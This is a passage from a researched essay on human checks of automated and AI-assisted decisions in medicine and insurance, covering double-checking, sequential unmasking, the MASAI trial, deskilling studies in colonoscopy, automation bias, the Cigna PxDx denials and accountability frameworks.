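The equivalent in medicine is a calculation that the second person does from scratch. PSNet's *Looking for Meds in All the Wrong Places* describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The right dose required four vials. She took 32 from three different dispensing machines, and the patient died within minutes of the infusion. If she had asked a colleague whether 32 vials of 250 mg make 8,000 mg, the colleague would have correctly said yes. A colleague who calculated the dose from the order alone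 would have arrived at four vials. The commentary recommends this independent calculation because it keeps the checker from simply agreeing with the first person.

At UCSF, the same rule would have meant asking a second pharmacist to work out the dose for a boy of that weight before seeing the dose on the order. Checking only that 38½ tablets was the right quantity for 160 mg per kilogram would not have caught the error.

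Blind reading takes more work than a quick countersignature, because the second person has to do the whole job and someone has to settle the disagreements. It also doesn't eliminate loafing, since a reader who can't see the first result still knows that there is one.

### Fixing the order in which an examiner sees information

Hiding the first conclusion doesn't help a single examiner who has to see both pieces of evidence in order to compare them. Once she has studied a suspect's print, she may find its features in a blurred print from the crime scene. Linear sequential unmasking, which Dror, Thompson and colleagues proposed in 2015, deals with this by fixing the sequence:

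1. The examiner sees only the trace from the crime scene. She records the features she finds and how sure she is of them.
2. She then sees the suspect's print and makes the comparison.
3. She may go back and change her first analysis, but only within limits set in advance, and the original notes stay on file with the changes.

The last rule matters because a second look is sometimes right. A clear print can draw the examiner's attention to a real detail that she overlooked in a poor one. If the changes are recorded, a reviewer can at least see which features the examiner found before the clear print showed her what to look for.

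The original method covers only comparisons between a trace and a reference sample. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends it to expert decisions in general. Experts first form an impression from the raw evidence. They then receive everything else in order, starting with the items that are most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. A colleague's opinion would usually come late.

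This goes further than having a person judge before she sees the machine's answer. The overdose shows why that could matter. A pharmacist might see the patient's weight and diagnosis first, write down a dose, then see the order, and finally see that the physician has confirmed it. Someone or something has to manage what she sees, though. In a forensic laboratory, this requires a case manager who knows the whole file and does none of the analysis. In a hospital, the software could do it fairly easily, since it already controls what appears on each screen.

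Critics of such procedures can fairly reply that context is often part of the evidence. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough rightly reads a shadow on the lung differently. Sequential unmasking addresses this by delaying the context without withholding it, but the delay takes time and gives her two readings to reconcile. Practical evidence for the method is also limited. Its support comes mostly from experiments that show how context biases experts, and much less from trials that count errors in working laboratories before and after its introduction.

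Having the contractor write down a careful description of the thief before she saw any photographs also wouldn't have saved Robert Williams, because she would still have based it on the video.

### A screening trial that rationed the second reader

If second checks are expensive and often add little, an organisation might do better to use them selectively. The largest test of this idea is MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial in which radiologists with AI support found more cancers than the usual two radiologists. In the AI group, software first scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas in the riskier examinations.

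The trial cut the number of readings by 44%. The design should produce roughly that reduction if about a tenth of women score a 10, because the average then falls from 2 readings per woman to 1.1.

Finding more cancers with fewer readings is impressive, but detection alone can't show what got past all the checks. The better measure for that is the number of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Some of them grew in the meantime. Others were already there, and every reader missed them. The trial's results on this appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

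| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse. It didn't show that the AI prevented interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

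Taking away the second reader for most women did no detectable harm in this trial, even though the remaining reader wasn't independent of the software. It isn't clear why correlated misses didn't do more damage. The score may have been accurate enough that few cancers were left among the women with a single reader. Radiologists may also read more carefully when they know that no colleague will check the same images, which would be the opposite of social loafing. The trial can't separate these explanations because it tested the scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers together.

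The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have come to light before the next appointment. Some were probably dangerous tumours that doctors caught a year or two early, which could save lives. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women had unnecessary treatment. Both kinds raise the sensitivity figure, and telling them apart will take results from later screening rounds. The trial was not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer.

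MASAI also took place in one region of Sweden, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. A hospital with a different product would need to know how many cancers that product scores as low risk, because one radiologist instead of two would read those scans. Mammography also has an advantage over the allergy example, because the remaining radiologist still looks at the original image and can find a tumour that the software has scored as low risk.

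## What happens to skill when experts do only part of the work

To find a tumour that software has scored as low risk, a radiologist must still be able to read a mammogram without its help. Dividing the work can weaken that ability. Experts can lose a skill they once had (deskilling), and newcomers may never acquire it. Even someone whose skill is intact can lose track of a case because software or colleagues have handled the earlier steps.

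The physician who prescribed amoxicillin had lost track of the case. She presumably knew that amoxicillin is a penicillin, so a refresher course on antibiotics wouldn't have helped her. She needed a few minutes to read the referral letter. A hospital that calls all of these problems deskilling is likely to pay for training when its staff need time or information.

### The operator who keeps only the hard part

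*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described all three problems in industrial plants. Engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, which mostly meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

Taking over is harder than routine control because something has usually gone wrong. The operator needs more skill than average but has had less practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, so the output swings around the target. A former expert who has only been monitoring may control the plant like a beginner, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

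Operators learn how a plant behaves by applying what they know and getting feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the people monitoring automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. A hospital that splits up its work could likewise miss a problem with training in the first years, because nearly all its staff will have trained under the old arrangement.

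Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to respond quickly to a fault doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Monitoring is also harder than it looks. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

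### Taking over in the middle of a task

Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty of taking over from a machine. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey examined it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of four stages, which run from acquiring information to carrying out a decision, or if it took over a later stage.

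They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the measure tended to rise as automation increased.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
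| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened performance when it failed. This trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues think people stay aware of the situation when they choose the action themselves. If people's ability to take over when automation fails is a serious concern, they recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

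The −0.90 figure calls for caution because the researchers looked for this boundary only after seeing their overall results. Only two of the six experiments appear, from their individual figures, to have measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same team had run both. The meta-analysis also counted only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was.

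The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. They had no long-held professional skill to lose, so the results are better evidence about losing track of a task than about deskilling.

Later critics questioned whether such results can guide design. Kaber, whose own experiments are among the 18, was concerned that individual experiments had inconsistent findings. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that refinements to the trade-off model could address some of his concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Hospitals are complex systems, so while the general direction of the trade-off is plausible there, its size could be quite different.

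An experiment with pilots fits the recommendation to leave the final action to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified a target, and either the pilot or the automation controlled the weapon's release. Pilots who kept control of the release responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation.

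In the hospital example, though, leaving the final choice of drug to the physician didn't protect the patient, because making that choice could keep the physician alert only to the facts on her screen.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experienced doctors comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced polyp-detecting software. After that introduction, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each centre to allow time for the doctors to get used to the software.

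Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the colonoscope, when they do most of the inspection.

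The patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They couldn't adjust for everything, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

The results with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be due to chance. If AI improves detection, as many trials have found, either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were performing worse even with its help.

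A fall within three months would also be remarkably fast for people with decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone didn't cause the drop, because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much over a short period. That argument also counts against a true loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, the doctors could still find the adenomas but were not looking as hard, and the remedy might be quite different from retraining.

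The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful change. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating".

### Two studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing what happens when doctors lose the software. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the table's figures can be compared within a row but not between countries.

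| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

(In Poland, the last two columns cover the same months, since the doctors had AI on some days and not on others.)

The experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding such a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times their odds before (0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the adjusted figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A drop as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely for the Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

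It isn't an exact replication. The software was different, and the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with it than without it. Perhaps they never came to rely on it and so had nothing to unlearn. There were also only six of them.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues followed one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, which allowed a comparison of 4,712 matched patients. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed kept up a higher rate without it, while the weaker ones showed no significant change.

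In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that, in the same data, doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers note that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. They think unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause. The exchange does show a problem with the usual measure, the adenoma rate. A doctor can maintain her rate by finding many tiny growths, even if she becomes worse at finding deadly ones.

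These studies give hospitals reason to monitor how well doctors perform unaided, but not to expect a six-point drop. They also cover only one kind of work, a visual search in which the doctor still handles the instrument and looks at the bowel herself.

### Learning with the answer at hand

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but there was little sign that it had taught them what to look for. After the researchers removed the software, the doctors' odds of finding a polyp were about the same as at the start (1.03 times, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.34, adjusted for differences between patients). This estimate is rough because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that last phase. The trial also had no comparison group of beginners training without AI over the same months, so it can't show whether the software held anyone back.

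Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, randomly assigned 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is worrying for split work because people who check AI output have to find faults.

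Engineers who asked the assistant about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, did better on the quiz than those who handed over the writing or debugging. But the engineers chose how to use it, and the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The trial supports the claim that having AI available reduced learning in this task. The evidence for advising people to ask for explanations is weaker, though the advice is easy to follow.

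One session with one library also can't show what happens over a career. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that nobody can yet tell whether AI reduces skill formation across the population. Companies have large records of what people do with AI, but these don't show whether they become more capable on their own. Controlled experiments measure that more directly, but only in narrow groups, and the results depend heavily on how the AI is set up. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation.

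### What dividing the work adds

None of these studies varied how finely the work was divided, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. When software assists with a whole task, the person still sees the case directly. The Polish doctors saw every bowel they examined, with or without marks on the screen. A physician who receives only summaries, however, may go months without reading a referral letter. She then becomes slower at reading them, and she may also forget how often an important fact appears deep in a letter, which would make it harder for her to notice when a summary looks suspiciously clean.

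Someone who checks only the last output of an AI chain is even worse off, because her idea of a normal case comes from the software's output. If the software starts leaving out a certain kind of fact, she will gradually come to see its absence as normal.

Dividing the work can also cut off feedback. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia and treats it finds out within days if the antibiotic isn't working. The radiologist in the example sends off a report and may never hear what happened to the patient. If Bainbridge is right that practical knowledge needs feedback, the radiologist could read thousands of scans a year and still learn little from her mistakes.

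Trainees face a further problem, because organisations tend to automate the simple steps first, and beginners often learn on those steps. Summarising a four-page letter is tedious, but it makes a junior doctor decide which facts matter, and a senior colleague can correct her when she leaves one out. If software writes every summary, she may have to check its work for omissions before she has learned what belongs in a summary.

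Bainbridge observed that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder for experienced operators. A senior radiologist who reads only the scans that software flags as uncertain sees few ordinary ones to compare them with.

### Practising whole cases, working without AI and simulation

Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The usual proposals are sensible, but each addresses a different part of the problem.

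The simplest way to preserve skill is to schedule work without AI. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI disabled, either in routine work or in simulation, and track performance with and without AI separately. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend such sessions for trainees.

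After the Polish centres introduced the software, their doctors still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If the decline in detection was real, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. Detection held up at the Japanese hospital, where half of the rooms had no AI, but the Polish figures suggest that turning the software off regularly may not be enough to maintain skill. An endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma without AI usually gets no sign of the miss, so she practises the skill without finding out how well she does it.

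A hospital can provide that feedback fairly easily for scans by having the radiologist judge each one before seeing the software's answer. This order guards against wrong advice and may also preserve skill, because she reads every scan unaided and then immediately sees where the software disagrees. Every patient still gets the software's help. However, the veterinary radiologists who worked this way rarely changed their answers, and it is unclear how much people learn from disagreements they dismiss.

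Tracking each doctor's unaided results is difficult because detecting a decline takes many procedures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need more than 800 colonoscopies without AI in each period (a standard calculation, not from the study). Few doctors do that many in three months. A hospital would have to pool its doctors' results or test individuals on recorded cases with known answers.

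Simulation is most useful for failures that rarely happen in real work. A physician could practise on invented patients whose summaries lack an allergy or a current medicine, and learn afterwards what she missed. Bainbridge noted that a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Exercises can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so they should also teach general habits, such as going back to the source when two facts don't fit together.

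The remedy that best fits divided work is for experts to handle a whole case from time to time. A radiologist could occasionally follow a patient from the referral letter to the outcome of the treatment, and a physician could write the summary for one of her own patients. They would see the raw evidence again, learn what tends to get lost in the other steps and find out whether their decisions worked. In a hypothetical example where a whole case takes 20 minutes longer than a divided one, two a week would add 40 minutes to each doctor's work. None of the studies above shows how many whole cases would be enough.

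Trainees probably need whole cases first and more often. A junior doctor could reasonably write summaries by hand until a supervisor trusts them, and only then start checking the software's. The programming trial supports this indirectly, because the people who learned without AI did better on the questions about faults.

None of this helps a skilled person who has lost track of the case. She needs time with the current evidence before she has to act, which Bainbridge's operators got by coming in early. A hospital can provide that time by putting the letter one click away and leaving a few minutes in the schedule to read it.

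### Which skills can be allowed to lapse

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that much of what people call deskilling is "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist with good software might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilots. In their view, the shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

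The argument is sound, but the autopilot is an awkward example. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying. A pilot may need that skill within seconds, with no time to hand over to someone who has kept it up.

How much a lost skill matters depends largely on how the tool fails. If the flagging software crashes, the missing marks are obvious, and the hospital can delay routine scans or send them elsewhere. Bainbridge makes a similar point about plants that are simple and cheap to shut down, where automatic shutdown is the straightforward solution. But if the software runs normally and misses a tumour, the hospital depends on a radiologist who can find it unaided. Before letting a skill lapse, a designer should ask whether people without it would notice a wrong output, and whether the work could wait for someone who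 still has it.

A task that looks like a single skill may involve several, only some of which are safe to lose. At UCSF, staff could safely lose their speed at picking tablets once the robot took over, but not the ability to recognise that 38½ tablets is too many for one dose.

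## Making someone answerable for the whole decision

Brooke Levitt, the nurse at UCSF, thought 38½ tablets was a large dose but gave them to Pablo Garcia. Nobody had the job of checking whether the whole order made sense for the boy, along with the time to look into it and the authority to stop it.

Everyone can do their own part properly and still leave no one answerable for the whole decision. Competing explanations of how this happens point to different remedies.

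### Where the responsibility goes

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 paper on public officials. So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The hospital has the same problem, because the software company, the manager who chose the screen layout and the physician can each defend their own part and point to someone else's. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?* describes a bank whose scoring model marked down certain neighbourhoods. The bank says people made the final decisions, its staff say they followed the system, and the vendor says its clients choose the thresholds.

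Thompson thought individuals could still be held responsible. He wanted to judge each person by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known, rather than put all the blame on the person at the top or blame only the organisation as a whole. By that standard, the manager can't avoid responsibility by saying that the physician made the final decision.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", in which there may be nobody to hold responsible for what the machine does. People are normally responsible only for what they can control, and neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can fully predict its behaviour. No programmer wrote a rule that made the summarising software drop penicillin allergies, so it is hard to blame a programmer for the omission. But researchers have measured how often such software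 leaves things out, so the hospital could have known that some summaries would lack an important fact. Matthias's argument is therefore much weaker when applied to the choice to use the software without checking its summaries.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) worried that the person nearest to an automated system gets blamed for its failure, despite having had little control over it. She calls this a moral crumple zone because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In the hospital, the person who absorbs the blame is the physician, whose name is on the prescription.

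The three would expect different results from an inquiry into the amoxicillin. Thompson would expect a patient investigator to find several people who share the responsibility. Matthias would expect some of the responsibility to belong to nobody, however long the investigator looked. Elish would expect the investigator to blame the physician and stop looking too soon. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, considers who is responsible among the clinician, the developer and the institution, and regards the question as unresolved.

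Much of this disagreement is about blame after the event. Accountability is easier to arrange because a hospital can assign it in advance. A manager who agrees to answer for the summaries needs to be able to explain why the hospital uses the software, how often it fails and who checks it, but she doesn't need to control every omission.

### What people have to answer for

Accountability can also make people check more carefully, depending on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong instructions. Different groups knew they would have to justify either their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or how well they tracked a target, while a control group didn't have to justify anything.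 Being accountable for overall performance or accuracy reduced omission and commission errors, but being accountable for response times or tracking did not.

Another experiment by the same group shows how many errors there are to prevent. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes 80 students who did similar tasks with or without an aid. When the aid failed to announce six events, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. The researchers had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, so knowing that a machine makes mistakes evidently isn't enough to make people check it. The students even underestimated the aid, believing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

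Professional pilots responded differently from students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. An experimenter's questions probably add little sense of accountability for someone whose licence is already at stake, and the same may be true of physicians.

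A smaller study, Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), had more encouraging results. In it, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. They made more errors with the less reliable aid, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. With only about 13 students in each combination of reliability and accountability, this result could easily be due to chance.

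There is little evidence from newer AI systems. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people shared resources with an AI agent, and those who expected to have to justify their strategy shared more and took longer. These results are more about cooperation and effort than about catching errors. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment, directly tests whether accountability for an AI tool's errors changes how much people rely on its forecasts. It runs until December 2027 and has no results yet.

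### Answering for the process or the outcome

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). The choice matters most when errors are rare. In the earlier invented example, one summary in 200 leaves out a dangerous fact, so a physician who never opens the letter will avoid trouble from omissions in at least 199 cases out of 200. An organisation that judges her by outcomes will rate her as highly as a careful colleague, possibly for years.

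In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know, and who cares more about how they reached a decision than about a particular result. But when Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months, those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and their lead grew over time. Process accountability led people to share more useful knowledge, though.

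Forecasters find out fairly often whether they were right, so they can learn from outcomes. A physician who prescribes from an incomplete summary usually gets no such feedback. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, asks whether the choice between process and outcome accountability depends on the task, and it probably does. For physicians working from summaries, process accountability is the better choice, provided it doesn't become a formality. Asking the physician which allergies she found in the letter is a better test than asking whether she opened it.

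### A signature in 1.2 seconds

A doctor can sign a decision after almost no review, as reportedly happened at the health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed certain tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each. Software compared claims with the list, and Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took about ten seconds.

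Handling 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each, or two months of full-time work for nearly 30 doctors. A single medical director reportedly denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken more than 4,000 hours at two minutes each.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying in a letter signed by a medical director that the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

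Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, the company disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds and states that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one hardly matters for accountability, because doctors who signed batches of denials from a paper list would be exercising just as little judgement.

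Patients who sued in 2023 had insurance plans that required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with that wording. He let part of the case go ahead but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. As Courthouse News explains, a judge at this stage considers only whether a claim is plausible.

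The facts are still in dispute. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial is set for 30 November 2027. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 the patients asked to sue on behalf of 3 million people.

### The decision behind the signature

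If the reporting is accurate, Cigna made the most important decisions long before anyone signed a letter. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Cigna estimated in a presentation that this would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience". It added the test. Whoever approved that change decided more claims at once than a doctor could review in three months at two minutes each, but the letters to patients carried a medical director's name.

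Cigna could also have afforded to spend more than 1.2 seconds on each claim. The expected saving was about $135 per denied claim, while two minutes of a doctor's time costs about $7 at an assumed $200 an hour. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a full review, could cost a few hundred dollars, more than the company would save. The savings therefore depended on skipping the full review, but not on skipping a short look at the claim.

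Appeals were the remaining check, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. PBS News Hour reported that customers of US insurers appealed about 0.2% of the 49 million denials in 2021. Patients may not know who or what made the decision. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes how hard it can be to prove that an algorithm handled an insurance claim. Three of the patients suing Cigna lost their remaining legal claims because their denials had not gone through PxDx.

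### One owner who can stop the process

The simplest design is to name a decision owner, one person who answers for the whole decision rather than a single step. Cigna formally had this already, since each denial carried a doctor's signature. But according to the former employees, the doctors had neither the time to think about a claim nor the patient's file to base a judgement on.

In a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), US physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that a physician has to make the final choice of treatment and answer for it, because that choice means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. In their view, a physician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in how it turns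 out.

A medical director who signs 50 denials in ten seconds meets neither condition. The physician in the hospital example met both, but she reasoned from an incomplete summary. The standard therefore needs a third condition, access to the evidence. She would have needed the letter, about two minutes to find the allergies and current medicines in it, and the authority to delay the first dose until she found them.

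Formal authority isn't enough if using it is difficult or puts the person who has it at a disadvantage. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. This made them accountable for speed, but in the flight experiment, holding students accountable for speed did not reduce their errors. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance.

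In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings also warns that decision-support software can weaken users' sense of responsibility. A button that approves 50 denials at once seems likely to do that. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting an output should therefore take no more work than accepting it.

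Accepting responsibility also doesn't guarantee that someone will step in. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving cars in which people accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of being in control had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over when something went wrong. A hospital can count how often its decision owners stop or send back a case. If one of them hasn't done so in a year, either the earlier steps are very good or she is an owner in name only.

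### A map of who answers for what

UK financial regulation addresses the choices made by senior managers. In 2013, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the rules that followed, which took effect for banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Banks also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together without gaps. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can punish that manager only if it shows that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

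In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB properly checked whether its supplier was ready. The case resembles a failed handoff, since the regulator held him responsible for accepting the output of an earlier step too easily, although he hadn't built the system.

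At Cigna, such a map would have shown who was responsible for the list, who set the time for each review and who had to act on successful appeals. The person responsible for the list would have needed time to examine each new entry, a sample of patient files showing whom it affected, and the power to remove it. The managers who set the workload would have needed the budget to hire more doctors or the authority to accept fewer denials.

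The UK rules make it easier to find the person responsible after a failure. It is harder to show that they also prevent failures, because they were introduced alongside many other banking reforms. A complete map of responsibilities can also be wrong if managers sign for areas they don't control.

### A clinician who answers for the software

A hospital can also put a clinician in charge of the software's risks. In England, two NHS standards require this: DCB0129 for companies that make health software and DCB0160 for organisations that use it. Each company or organisation must have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer oversees a log of hazards (ways the software could harm a patient) and a report giving the case for accepting the remaining risks.

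For the summarising software, "leaves out an allergy" should be among the first entries in the log. The officer would then have to say what prevents the omission from harming a patient. "The physician will notice" would be a poor answer if physicians read the summary instead of the letter. The officer could instead require the screen to show the original passage on allergies.

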